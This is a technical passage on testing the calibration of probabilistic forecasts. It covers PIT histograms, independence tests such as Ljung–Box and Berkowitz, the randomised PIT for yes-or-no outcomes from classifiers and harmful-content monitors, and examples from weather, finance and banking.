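An interval that is too wide wastes precision, while one that is too narrow can be dangerous. A robot that understates the uncertainty of its position may drive off a ledge. For safety-critical systems, Valentin proposes a one-sided test that measures only how far coverage falls short:

$$D_N^+ = \sup_{0\le\lambda\le1}\bigl(\lambda - \hat c(\lambda)\bigr), \qquad c_\alpha^+ = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

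For 365 forecasts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the critical value is 0.064. Any system whose intervals are too wide passes the test.

Valentin describes this test as effectively blind to bias, but that is true only of small biases. If the spread is correct and the centre is off by a quarter of a standard deviation, the expected gap in U is 10 percentage points, but coverage falls short by at most 1.5 points. The ordinary test would usually reject this forecaster, while the one-sided test would usually pass it. If the centre is off by a whole standard deviation, coverage falls short by up to 21 points and the one-sided test rejects as well. That seems right for a safety test, since misplaced intervals also fail to contain the outcome.

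A more general objection is that all these tests will reject any real model given a large enough sample, because no real model is exactly right and the critical value shrinks towards zero as N grows. Suppose the true standard deviation is 3% larger than the stated one. Coverage then falls short by at most 1.4 points, which few users would notice. But the one-sided critical value drops to 1.4 points at about 7,300 forecasts, and a busy system may issue that many in a day.

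Valentin's answer is a tolerance band. The engineer decides in advance how large a shortfall is acceptable, typically between 1 and 5 points, and adds it to the critical value. The system passes if

$$\hat c(\lambda) \ge \lambda - c_\alpha^+ - \varepsilon_{\text{tol}} \quad\text{for every } \lambda.$$

With a tolerance of 2 points, the permitted shortfall is 8.4 points for 365 forecasts and approaches 2 points as the sample grows. The null hypothesis is now that true coverage is never more than 2 points below the stated level. The model with the 3% error satisfies this hypothesis, so the test will reject that model at most 5% of the time at any sample size. The tolerance is an engineering judgment about what the system is for and can't be derived from statistics.

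Valentin tried the tests on a year of temperature forecasts for one weather station. The forecaster used a regression on the previous 30 days and issued a normal distribution each day. The forecasts failed the ordinary test on U (p = 0.001) but passed the one-sided test on V, even without a tolerance. They failed separate tests of 18 coverage levels with the Bonferroni correction when no tolerance was allowed, but passed with a tolerance of 2 points.

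Valentin's explanation for the rejection on U, a small bias in the centre of the forecasts, may be incomplete. With 365 forecasts, a p-value of 0.001 implies a gap of about 10 percentage points. The average forecast was within about 0.1°C of the average temperature, and a constant bias of that size would produce a gap of only about 1 percentage point, given the average stated standard deviation of 3.2°C. Lopsided errors, which a normal distribution can't represent, could account for more of the gap.

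### Why example B passes

Example B issues the same forecast every time, an equal mixture of the outcome distributions in easy and hard periods. Write G₁ and G₂ for the CDFs of those two distributions. Half of the outcomes come from each, so the share of PIT values at or below u is, on average,

$$\tfrac12 G_1\bigl(F^{-1}(u)\bigr) + \tfrac12 G_2\bigl(F^{-1}(u)\bigr) = F\bigl(F^{-1}(u)\bigr) = u.$$

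The PIT values are uniform when pooled, although they are far from uniform in either kind of period.

| U between | Easy periods | Hard periods | Whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.5% | 19.5% | 10% |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 7.5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 12.7% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 14.4% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 14.9% | 5.1% | 10% |

The upper half of the scale mirrors the lower half. In easy periods the histogram is humped because B's spread is too wide, and in hard periods it is U-shaped because the spread is too narrow. The two histograms add up to an exactly flat one.

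No uniformity test can therefore distinguish B from a faultless forecaster. That includes the tests on V, since V is uniform whenever U is. More data and finer bins don't help. B would fail only if a sample contained many more periods of one kind than of the other. If 65% of a year's outcomes came from hard periods, for example, coverage would fall short by as much as 7 points, and the one-sided test could reject B. But the rejection would be due to that year's unusual mixture of periods, which would even out over a longer record.

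Diebold and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating 8,000 financial returns that alternated between calm and volatile stretches. They first issued the same normal distribution every time, with the correct long-run mean and variance. The histogram had a bump in the middle and a wing at each end, because the pooled returns don't follow a normal distribution. They then estimated the long-run distribution from the first 4,000 returns and issued it unchanged for the other 4,000. The histogram became "almost perfect", because only estimation error could make it uneven, but the forecasts still didn't change with volatility.

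Gneiting and colleagues found the same for a forecaster that ignores changes in the centre of the distribution. In 10,000 simulated forecasts, the 90% intervals of their climatological forecaster contained 90.7% of outcomes, and those of the ideal forecaster contained 90.0%. Both PIT histograms were essentially flat, but the climatological forecaster's intervals were 41% wider. Such a forecast is ideal, in a sense Gneiting and Resin define precisely, for someone who has no information about the present occasion. The forecaster's fault is that it ignores available information, and a PIT histogram doesn't depend on what information was available.

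A histogram can also be flat when the forecasts could still be improved. In one simulation in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, the forecasts alternated between periods of being too narrow and periods of being too wide, and the pooled histogram was close to flat. A fixed correction based on all past PIT values left the forecasts almost unchanged, because the pooled values were already nearly uniform. A correction that kept adjusting to recent PIT values did better in all ten repetitions, raising the average log score (the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome) by 0.07 to 0.09.

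Uniformity tests miss this kind of fault because they don't use the order of the values. A histogram counts how many values fall in each bin, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic depends on how many are at or below each u. If the evaluator shuffles the stream, these counts stay the same, and so does the result of any test that uses only the counts.

Shuffling changes whether B has a fault. B's constant forecast is the best possible if easy and hard occasions arrive in an unpredictable order, but not if they arrive in long periods that can be recognized from recent outcomes. After an outcome falls outside B's 50% interval, the next one also falls outside about 60% of the time in the original stream, but only half the time in the shuffled stream, where successive outcomes are unrelated.

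## Independence over time and what it reveals

If a system's forecasts are the best that past outcomes allow, earlier PIT values can't help predict later ones, as Diebold and colleagues proved in 1998. Evaluators can use this result to detect the fault in example B, which no uniformity test can detect.

### The independence theorem

Suppose a system forecasts the outcomes Y₁, Y₂, …, Y_N one step ahead, and each outcome arrives before the next forecast. Let F_t be the CDF that the system issues for Y_t. By the theorem, if every F_t is continuous, strictly increasing, and the true distribution of Y_t given all earlier outcomes, then the PIT values U_t = F_t(Y_t) are independent as well as uniform. If outcomes arrive late, the PIT values can be dependent even when the forecasts have no fault.

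To prove it, fix any history of outcomes up to time t − 1. Given that history, F_t is a fixed function, and the argument for a single forecast applies:

$$P(U_t \le u \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1}) = F_t\bigl(F_t^{-1}(u)\bigr) = u.$$

The answer is u whatever the history was. The earlier values U₁, …, U_{t−1} depend only on that history, so knowing them doesn't change the distribution of U_t. Applying this to each forecast in turn gives

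$$P(U_1\le u_1,\dots,U_N\le u_N) = u_1u_2\cdots u_N,$$

which is the definition of independent uniform values.

Diebold and colleagues reach the same result through densities. They write the joint density of the PIT values as a product of ratios, one for each forecast, where each ratio is the true density of the outcome divided by the forecast density. If every forecast is right, every ratio is 1. *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1997), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the theorem still holds if the forecaster also uses other predictors, as long as each forecast is the true distribution given those predictors and the past outcomes.

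Example B doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition. Its forecast is the true long-run distribution, but not the true distribution given recent outcomes, which show whether the period is easy or hard.

### The simulation with four forecasts

The 8,000 financial returns that Diebold and colleagues simulated come from a GARCH process, a standard model of markets with calm and volatile stretches. Each return is a random draw multiplied by √h_t, where the variance h_t depends on the previous return and the previous variance:

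$$h_t = 0.01 + 0.13\,y_{t-1}^2 + 0.86\,h_{t-1}.$$

A large return in either direction raises the next variance. The coefficients 0.13 and 0.86 add up to 0.99, so any excess over the long-run variance of 1 shrinks by about 1% per step on average and takes about 69 steps to halve. The random draws come from a t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution.

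Diebold and colleagues compared four forecasts, using the first half of the returns for any estimation and the second half for evaluation. For each forecast they drew a histogram of the PIT values and four correlograms, one for the deviations of U from its mean and one each for their squares, cubes and fourth powers. A correlogram plots the autocorrelation of a series at each lag, with bounds at ±1.96/√N that independent values would exceed only about 5% of the time at any one lag.

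| Forecast | Histogram | Squared deviations of U |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with variance 1, every time | Bump in the middle, a wing at each end | Strongly autocorrelated |
| Long-run distribution, estimated once and then frozen | Almost flat | Strongly autocorrelated |
| GARCH variance with a normal shape | Slight bump and slight wings | No sign of autocorrelation |
| GARCH variance with a t shape (correct) | Flat | No sign of autocorrelation |

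The GARCH forecast with a normal shape follows the changes in volatility but gives extreme returns too little probability. An evaluator who looked only at the histograms would prefer the frozen distribution, which ignores those changes.

The pattern was similar for daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. Diebold and colleagues estimated their models on 4,133 days from 1962 to 1978 and tested the forecasts on 4,298 days from 1979 to 1995. With a fixed normal forecast, the squares and fourth powers were strongly autocorrelated. With a GARCH forecast, all signs of neglected volatility disappeared, although the histogram still had a slight bump and wings.

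### Which dependence points to which fault

If a forecast's centre is too low for a while, outcomes keep falling in its upper half and U stays above 0.5. Autocorrelation of U therefore suggests that the centre doesn't follow changes in the outcomes. If the spread is too narrow for a while, outcomes keep falling far from the centre on both sides. U then jumps between values near 0 and values near 1, and its average stays at about 0.5. The squared deviations and the folded PIT, V = |2U − 1|, don't depend on the side, so they stay high throughout.

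In example B, the size of this effect can be calculated exactly. B's CDF is the average of the easy and hard CDFs, so V is the average of two probabilities. One is the probability that a draw from the easy distribution would land closer to zero than the actual outcome, and the other is the same probability for a draw from the hard distribution. In an easy period, the first averages 1/2 because the outcome and the draw have the same distribution. The second is the chance that a normal draw with standard deviation 1.5 lands closer to zero than one with standard deviation 0.5, which is (2/π) arctan(1/3) ≈ 0.205. In a hard period, the two averages are (2/π) arctan(3) ≈ 0.795 and 1/2. So

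$$E[V \mid \text{easy}] = \tfrac12(0.5+0.205) = 0.352,\qquad E[V \mid \text{hard}] = \tfrac12(0.795+0.5) = 0.648.$$

V's average in each kind of period is 0.148 away from the overall mean of 0.5. Two values of V from the same period therefore tend to be low together or high together, and their covariance is 0.148² ≈ 0.0218. A uniform variable has variance 1/12 ≈ 0.0833, so the autocorrelation of V within long periods is 0.0218/0.0833 ≈ 0.26. By symmetry, U averages 0.5 in both kinds of period, so its autocorrelation is exactly zero.

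| Series | Mean in easy periods | Mean in hard periods | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| V | 0.352 | 0.648 | 0.26 |
| (U − 0.5)² | 0.043 | 0.124 | 0.30 |

With 200 forecasts, the usual bound is 1.96/√200 ≈ 0.14, so the autocorrelations of V and of the squared deviations should be easy to detect.

These figures assume that nearly all neighbouring forecasts fall in the same period. If easy and hard periods alternate and each lasts L steps, the autocorrelation of V at lag k is 0.26 × (1 − 2k/L) for lags up to L. With periods of 50 steps, it is 0.25 at lag 1. With periods of 10 steps, it is 0.21 at lag 1, zero at lag 5 and −0.26 at lag 10, where every pair has one forecast from an easy period and one from a hard period. If easy and hard occasions arrive in an unpredictable order, the autocorrelation is zero at every lag.

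Recording only whether each outcome fell inside an interval loses some of this information. If the forecasts are correct, that record should behave like independent tosses of a weighted coin, a result Diebold and colleagues credit to the economist Peter Christoffersen. In example B, the record has an autocorrelation of 0.19 for the 50% interval and 0.11 for the 90% interval, compared with 0.26 for V.

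A fault in the forecast's centre can produce the opposite pattern. Suppose the spread stays at 1 while the true centre alternates between −1 and +1 in long periods, and the forecaster always issues an equal mixture of the two distributions. U then averages 0.29 in one kind of period and 0.71 in the other, which gives it an autocorrelation of 0.53. V has the same distribution in both kinds of period, so its autocorrelation is zero.

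Real faults seldom separate this cleanly. If the centre is badly wrong in some periods and right in others, both U and V can be autocorrelated. Diebold and colleagues warn that the type of dependence in U need not match what the forecaster missed. In their example, a forecaster who gets the changing variance exactly right but assumes the wrong distribution shape can still leave some dependence in U. Autocorrelation in V is therefore a reason to check the spread, but it doesn't prove that the spread is wrong.

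A case close to example B is common in banking. Gordy and McNeil (2018), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, report that for nearly two decades most large banks had forecast the next day's trading losses mainly with some form of historical sampling, which treats past market changes as the possible changes for the next day. The plain version ignores current volatility, although some banks rescale the past changes to account for it. Since 2013, US banks have had to report to regulators where each trading day's actual result fell in the previous day's forecast distribution. These reports amount to a series of PIT values. Gordy and McNeil test |2U − 1| for autocorrelation because they expect U itself to be uncorrelated when only the volatility is wrong.

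They also cite evidence from 2001 to 2014 that five large US banks overestimated their possible losses before and after the financial crisis and underestimated them during it. Tests on the crisis period rejected independence at four of the five banks.

### The Ljung–Box test

A correlogram requires a judgment about many lags at once. The Ljung–Box test combines them into one statistic.

1. Choose a series x_t, such as U, V or the squared deviations of U, and the number of lags m.
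2. Compute the autocorrelation at each lag k from 1 to m:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{N}(x_t-\bar x)(x_{t-k}-\bar x)}{\sum_{t=1}^{N}(x_t-\bar x)^2}.$$

3. Combine the squared autocorrelations:

$$Q = N(N+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{r_k^2}{N-k}.$$

4. Reject independence if Q exceeds the critical value of the chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of m squared independent standard normal variables. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this value is 11.07 for five lags and 31.41 for twenty.

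In example B, with 200 forecasts and periods of 50, the autocorrelations of V at lags 1 to 5 are about 0.25, 0.24, 0.23, 0.22 and 0.21. If the sample values matched these, Q would be about 54, nearly five times the critical value. Q grows roughly in proportion to N, so the fault is easier to detect in a longer stream.

The same test has almost no power when applied to U because every true autocorrelation is zero, though it does reject slightly too often. The variance of r_k is about 1/N for independent values but about 1.24/N in example B, where large deviations of U cluster in hard periods and make the products in the numerator more variable. A five-lag test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would therefore reject B about 11% of the time when periods are long. Collecting more data doesn't raise this figure.

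The choice of m, the number of lags, matters too. *Recurrent Barycenter Encoder* trained five copies of a neural network on four-hourly Bitcoin returns and tested the residuals, the part of each return that the network couldn't predict. On the training data, the squared residuals passed the test with five lags for all five copies (p-values from 0.40 to 0.69) but failed with ten (0.005 to 0.027). Six steps make a day, so ten lags cover a full daily cycle and five don't. The correlogram of the squared residuals had peaks at lags of one day, one week and two weeks. The network had no information about the time of day or the day of the week. An operator whose traffic follows a daily or weekly rhythm needs enough lags to cover it.

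### The Berkowitz test

*Testing Density Forecasts, with Applications to Risk Management* (Berkowitz, 2001) proposes a test that checks the average level, spread and independence of the values together.

1. Convert each PIT value to a normal score, Z_t = Φ⁻¹(U_t). If the U values are independent and uniform, the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Fit a model in which each score may depend on the previous one:

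$$Z_t - \mu = \rho\,(Z_{t-1}-\mu) + \varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

3. Compute L, the logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to the observed scores, once with the best-fitting values of μ, σ² and ρ and once with the values that ideal forecasts imply, which are 0, 1 and 0.
4. Compare the two:

$$\text{LR} = 2\,\bigl[L(\hat\mu,\hat\sigma^2,\hat\rho) - L(0,1,0)\bigr].$$

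5. Reject if LR exceeds the critical value of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is 7.81 at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

An evaluator interested only in independence can test ρ = 0 alone, with one degree of freedom and a critical value of 3.84. Berkowitz argues for using normal scores on the grounds that tests on U itself need large samples to be reliable.

The test misses the fault in example B. The pooled PIT values are exactly uniform, so the pooled scores are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Their autocorrelation is zero by symmetry, so ρ is zero. Only their variance changes, from 0.34 in easy periods to 1.66 in hard ones, but the model has a single σ² for the whole stream. As with the Ljung–Box test on U, the changing variance causes some extra rejections, and the test of ρ = 0 would reject about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

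De Raaij and Raunig (2002), in *Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests*, confirmed the weakness by simulation. They generated 10,000 series of returns from a GARCH process at each of four lengths, from 500 to 4,000 observations. They tested three faulty forecasts: one with the right changes in variance but the wrong shape, a fixed normal distribution, and the long-run distribution of the returns. The Berkowitz test rejected each forecast between 2% and 4.1% of the time at every length.

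These rates are below even the nominal 5%, probably because de Raaij and Raunig fitted the forecasts to the same data they used for the test. Fitting fixes the mean and variance of the scores at almost exactly 0 and 1, so only ρ can contribute much to the statistic.

Berkowitz also suggested an extended version that adds squares of earlier scores to the model, but it did little better in the simulations. It uses those squares to predict the next score itself, but in a case like B they help to predict only the size of the next score. The expected next score is zero whatever came before.

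The fix is to predict the squared score. De Raaij and Raunig regressed Z_t² on the five preceding squares and tested whether all five coefficients were zero. This test often rejected the two forecasts that ignored changes in volatility and almost never rejected the one that followed them. A separate normality test almost always rejected the forecast with the wrong shape and the fixed normal forecast, but never the long-run distribution. Only the test on squares could detect the fault in that forecast, as in example B.

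*A Likelihood Ratio and Markov Chain-Based Method to Evaluate Density Forecasting* (2019) proposes a joint test of the distribution and of dependence that, unlike Berkowitz's, requires no formula for how each value depends on the one before it.

### Levels and squares in real forecasts

The difference between the two kinds of test is large in practice. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, tested simple models that economists often use. For each target, 32 models predicted the next quarter from the target's own past and, in most cases, one other economic variable. Each forecast was a normal distribution with parameters estimated from the latest 40 quarters. The table gives the number of models that each test rejected at the 5% level. The Ljung–Box tests used four lags.

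| Target | Ljung–Box on U | Ljung–Box on squared deviations | Berkowitz test of ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0 of 32 | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Output growth | 1 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

All the models forecast the same inflation series and probably missed the same changes in volatility, so the 28 rejections are not separate pieces of evidence. Still, an evaluator who tested only U or ρ would have found almost no sign of dependence. Berkowitz's joint test did reject nearly all the inflation models, but because the scores had the wrong mean or variance. That result alone could lead someone to correct the average centre or spread by a fixed amount, which would not make the forecasts follow changes in volatility.

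In *Recurrent Barycenter Encoder*, the Bitcoin forecasts whose PIT values failed the Ljung–Box test only on the squares were averages of the five copies' CDFs. On 1,000 later returns, their intervals had almost perfect coverage:

| Stated level | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural forecast | 24.0% | 50.1% | 74.7% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| GARCH forecast with a normal shape | 35.6% | 62.1% | 81.7% | 91.5% | 96.3% |

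But Q for the squared deviations of the neural forecast's PIT values was 46.6 with 20 lags, well above the critical value of 31.4. Q for the squared raw returns was 155, so the network had captured much of the change in volatility, but not all of it. The GARCH forecast had the opposite result. Its coverage was far off at most levels, but the squares of its errors, measured in forecast standard deviations, passed the test (Q = 19.2). Diebold and colleagues built the same two faults into their simulation.

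However, the parts of the returns that the individual copies couldn't predict passed the squared test on the same data, with Q between 16.9 and 27.5. Averaging the copies may have introduced the dependence. Or a few extreme returns may have dominated the squares and hidden a weaker pattern, since that series is unbounded, whereas U always lies between 0 and 1. Either way, users would receive the average forecast, so its PIT values are the ones to test.

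The network's forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of uniformity (p = 0.19) but failed both independence tests. The dissertation suggests that the size of the random changes in this weather index varies over time in a way the network could not represent. A simple statistical model that used the previous four days had the same problem.

### Faults in only part of the stream

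A forecaster may also be well calibrated for years and then deteriorate. The theorem implies that the PIT values have the same uniform distribution at every point in the stream, and evaluators can test this directly.

One method is the econometrician Donald Andrews's test for a single break. The evaluator splits the stream at every possible date except those near the ends, compares the average of U or U² before and after each split, and keeps the largest difference. The critical value accounts for the search over dates. Rossi and Sekhposyan applied this test to their forecasts. For output growth a year ahead, they found a break in the average of U² for 16 of the 32 models. For inflation a quarter ahead, they found none, although the squared deviations were autocorrelated for 28 models.

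The two results for inflation are compatible, because a test for one lasting change has little power against repeated switches. In example B with 20 periods of 50 forecasts each, the average of V differs by 0.30 between neighbouring periods. But if the test considers splits between 15% and 85% of the way through the stream, each side of a split contains both kinds of period, so the expected averages before and after it differ by at most about 0.06.

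Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013), in *Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities*, developed a test for forecasts that may be wrong throughout the stream or only in part of it. For each level r and each fraction τ of the stream, they add up how far the number of PIT values at or below r departs from what uniformity implies:

$$\Psi(\tau,r) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{t\le \tau N}\bigl(\mathbf 1[U_t\le r]-r\bigr).$$

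The statistic is the largest value, over all r and τ, of

$$\bigl(\Psi(\tau,r)-\tau\,\Psi(1,r)\bigr)^2 + \Psi(1,r)^2.$$

The term Ψ(1, r)² is large if the pooled values are not uniform, as in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The other term is large if the departures from uniformity are concentrated in one part of the stream. In simulations, a test based only on the pooled values detected a constant fault better, and a test based only on changes detected shifting parameters better. But the test for changes had no power against a constant fault, while the combined test had good power in both cases.

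It still can't replace testing the autocorrelation of V. In an easy period of 50 forecasts, example B produces on average 6 fewer values below 0.2 than uniformity implies, and the following hard period produces 6 more. The expected sum therefore stays within 6 of zero however long the stream is, and dividing by √N makes the deviation harder to notice as N grows.

The combined test is better suited to a lasting change. Rossi and Sekhposyan applied it to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which US economists give probabilities for ranges of inflation and output growth. The test rejected the forecasts of current-year inflation and dated the most likely break to the second quarter of 1979, around the time Paul Volcker took over the Federal Reserve and changed its monetary policy. The forecasts were much better calibrated before the break, but afterwards the economists gave far too much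 probability to extreme inflation. The pooled histogram for 1968 to 2011 showed the miscalibration, but not that most of it began in 1979.

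## Yes-or-no outcomes from classifiers and monitors

The independence theorem assumes that the forecast distribution is continuous, which is never true when the outcome is yes or no. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability that the system gives to the event. The forecast CDF, F, is 1 − p at 0 and 1 at 1, so F(Y) has only two possible values. In example A, where every answer is given an 85% chance of being right, F(Y) is 0.15 for each wrong answer and 1 for each right one. The histogram of these values would have two spikes even if the system had no fault. Kheifets and Velasco (2017) point out in *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* that when p varies, the values can also be dependent even if every forecast is correct. For example, high stated probabilities may come in runs, and F(Y) depends on p whenever Y is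 0.

### The randomised PIT

The usual repair is to add a random draw:

$$U \text{ is uniform on } \begin{cases}(1-p,\;1) & \text{if the event happens,}\\(0,\;1-p) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a monitor gives a command a 30% chance of being harmful. If the command is harmful, the evaluator draws a number U uniformly between 0.7 and 1, and otherwise between 0 and 0.7. If the 30% estimate is correct, U falls in the upper range 30% of the time, and that range covers 30% of the scale. U falls in the lower range the other 70% of the time, and that range covers 70% of the scale, so U is uniform between 0 and 1.

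Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, give a general formula that also covers counts and continuous outcomes:

$$U = F(Y-) + W\,\bigl[F(Y)-F(Y-)\bigr].$$

Here F(Y−) is the forecast probability of values below the outcome, and W is a random number between 0 and 1. If F is continuous, the bracket is zero and U is the ordinary PIT. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2017) extends the definition to streams in which outcomes depend on earlier outcomes. Each forecast gets its own W, drawn independently of everything else, and ideal forecasts again produce independent uniform values.

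A uniformity test checks more for yes-or-no outcomes than for numeric ones. Resin and colleagues note that, for yes-or-no outcomes, uniform values are equivalent to auto-calibration, meaning that among occasions with the same stated probability, the event happens with that frequency. To see why, suppose the event happens with frequency q when the system states p. On those occasions, the density of U is (1 − q)/(1 − p) below the point 1 − p and q/p above it, so it jumps at 1 − p unless q = p. Different stated probabilities produce jumps at different points, so an error at one can't cancel an error at another.

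Example A still passes, because it states only one probability and that probability is right on average.

### How much signal the random draw removes

The random draw makes patterns over time harder to see. Write the residual as e = Y − p. The average of U is the midpoint of the interval it comes from, which is 1 − p/2 if the event happens and (1 − p)/2 if it doesn't. One formula covers both cases:

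$$E[U \mid Y, p] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e.$$

The draws are independent of one another, so they add nothing to the covariance between two values of U. At lag k,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(U_t,U_{t-k}) = \tfrac14\operatorname{Cov}(e_t,e_{t-k}).$$

But the draws do add to the variance of U, which is 1/12 for a uniform variable. Dividing by 1/12 shows that the autocorrelation of U is three times the autocovariance of the residuals. If p is constant and correct on average, the residuals have variance p(1 − p), so

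$$\operatorname{Corr}(U_t,U_{t-k}) = 3p(1-p)\,\operatorname{Corr}(e_t,e_{t-k}).$$

When p is constant, the residuals have the same autocorrelation as the outcomes. The power of a test on one lag depends on the autocorrelation times √N, where N is the number of forecasts, so halving the autocorrelation quadruples the number of forecasts needed for the same power.

| Stated probability | Share of the autocorrelation that remains | Increase in forecasts needed |
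|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.8 times |
| 0.85 | 0.38 | 7 times |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 14 times |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 1,100 times |

The table is the same for 0.01 as for 0.99, so a monitor of rare events loses nearly all the signal.

In example A, the average residual is +0.13 in easy periods and −0.13 in hard ones. When periods are long, the autocovariance is 0.13² = 0.0169. The residuals have variance 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so their autocorrelation is 0.13, while that of the randomised PIT is only 3 × 0.0169 = 0.05. A test on one lag at the 5% level has an even chance of detecting the fault when the autocorrelation equals 1.96/√N. That takes about 220 answers with the residuals and about 1,500 with the randomised PIT. (Far fewer are enough if the evaluator can observe difficulty itself.)

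The loss from using the randomised PIT instead of the residuals is much larger for a monitor that gives every message a 1% chance of being harmful, when the true share is 0.2% in quiet periods and 1.8% in equally long bursts. For this monitor, the same test needs about 92,000 messages with the residuals and about 100 million with the randomised PIT.

Kheifets and Velasco measured the loss for models of the US Federal Reserve's monthly interest-rate decisions, sorted into four ordered categories from large cuts to large rises. They simulated 100 months in which each decision depended partly on the previous one, then tested a model that ignored the previous decision. One test pooled the months, and the other compared neighbouring months. They also tried averaging over several random draws for each month, and replacing the draws with their exact average. The table gives rejection rates at the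 5% level for one of their four sets of economic predictors.

| Version | Neighbouring months | Pooled months |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 25.7% | 4.6% |
| Average of 25 draws | 82.7% | 11.7% |
| Average of 50 draws | 85.2% | 12.0% |
| No random draws | 89.2% | 13.2% |

The actual decisions from 1990 to 2006 gave a similar result. Kheifets and Velasco fitted eight models that ignored the previous decision. The test on neighbouring months without random draws rejected all eight, with p-values of 0.001. With a single draw, it rejected none, and the p-values ranged from 0.11 to 0.50. A single draw also makes the result depend partly on luck, so two evaluators with the same record can reach different conclusions.

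### Testing residuals and hits directly

For a yes-or-no outcome, averaging over ever more draws brings U closer to 1/2 + e/2. This has the same autocorrelation as the residual, so the evaluator can skip the draws and test the residuals. A suitable statistic for one lag is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t e_t\,e_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\sum_t e_{t-1}^2\;p_t(1-p_t)}}.$$

If every p_t is the true probability given the past, z is approximately standard normal for a long stream. The formula allows the stated probability to change from one forecast to the next. Constant overconfidence also makes the products positive on average, so an evaluator who wants to test only the order should first subtract the average residual.

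Economists developed a similar test for prediction intervals. In *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) criticises the common practice of checking only average coverage, since an interval can have the right coverage overall but be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in volatile ones. Christoffersen's test records a hit when the outcome falls inside the interval and a miss when it doesn't. It then compares how often hits follow hits with how often they follow misses, much like Dawid's check on the occasions right after an event.

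In example A, a right answer counts as a hit. With long periods, 1,000 pairs of neighbouring answers would on average divide as follows.

| Previous answer | Next right | Next wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 739 | 111 | 87% |
| Wrong | 111 | 39 | 74% |

Christoffersen's test compares two models of the stream. In one, the chance of a hit depends on whether the previous forecast was a hit, and in the other it doesn't. Twice the difference in their maximised log-likelihoods (the log-probabilities they give to the observed sequence) is 15.4 for these counts, above the 5% critical value of 3.84. A joint version also checks whether the overall hit rate matches the stated level.

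Wallis (2001) recasts the test as a chi-squared test for a table of counts. If neighbouring answers were unrelated, the four cells would contain about 722, 128, 128 and 22 pairs. Comparing the observed counts with these gives a chi-squared statistic of 17.6. The statistic equals the number of pairs times the squared autocorrelation of the hits, so the test is nearly the same as the one-lag test on residuals. Wallis also considers exact distributions for small samples, which matter when a stream contains few misses.

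The hit test suits a system whose stated level never changes. If a classifier correctly lowers its confidence in hard periods, its wrong answers still cluster there, so the hit test would reject it even though it has no fault. Its residuals average zero in both easy and hard periods, so a test on the residuals would pass it.

Rare events also make testing harder. Gordy and McNeil simulated 750 days of bank forecasts that had the right long-run distribution but ignored changes in volatility. They tested whether the previous four days helped to predict losses near or beyond the forecast's 99th percentile. When they used earlier extreme losses as predictors, the test rejected these forecasts 31.5% of the time, but it also rejected faultless ones 14.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%. When they used the fourth power of |2U − 1| from the earlier days, which also reflects less extreme results,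 the two rates were 32.6% and 6.7%. One of the ten real portfolios they studied had no result in the top or bottom 1% of the forecast distribution in three years, so they couldn't compute the version of the test that uses earlier extreme losses. Similarly, if a monitor's record contains no harmful items, its evaluator can't compute a test that uses earlier harmful items as predictors.

### Pooling lags and blocks

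A test on one lag uses little of the available evidence when periods are long. A block of 25 answers contains 24 neighbouring pairs but 300 pairs in all. If the block lies within one period, any of the 300 can show the fault. The squared average of the block's residuals combines all of them.

To test block averages when p is constant, the evaluator divides each squared average by its variance under the null hypothesis, p(1 − p)/25, and adds up the results. A total above the critical value of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per block counts against the system. The same method works for the randomised PIT after subtracting 1/2, with 1/12 in place of p(1 − p). The table gives the approximate number of answers needed for an even chance of detecting the fault in example A when each period lasts 50 answers.

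| Test | Residuals | Randomised PIT |
|---|---|---|
| One lag | 240 | 1,600 |
| Ljung–Box, five lags | Under 100 | 700 |
| Averages over blocks of 25 | 50 | 150 |

Block averages recover most of the power that the random draw removes, because averaging 25 independent draws cancels much of their noise. They also help test the monitor that always outputs 1%. That forecast implies 50 harmful messages in each block of 5,000, with a standard deviation of 7, but the actual number is about 10 in a quiet period and 90 in a burst.

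The evaluator has to choose the block length before seeing the data, and a bad choice can hide the fault. If each block in example A had 100 answers, it would contain as many easy answers as hard ones, and its average residual would be close to zero. Constant overconfidence also pushes block averages away from zero, so here too the evaluator must first subtract the overall average residual to test order alone.

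### The choice of event

An evaluator has to decide which event to code as 1. For a monitor, it could be "the item is harmful" or "the monitor's verdict was right", and the choice can determine whether a test detects anything.

Suppose a monitor assigns each item either a 90% or a 10% probability of being harmful, equally often and in no predictable order. Its verdict is right 98% of the time in easy periods and 82% in hard ones, which averages 90% overall. The table shows the share of items that are harmful, with the average residual in brackets.

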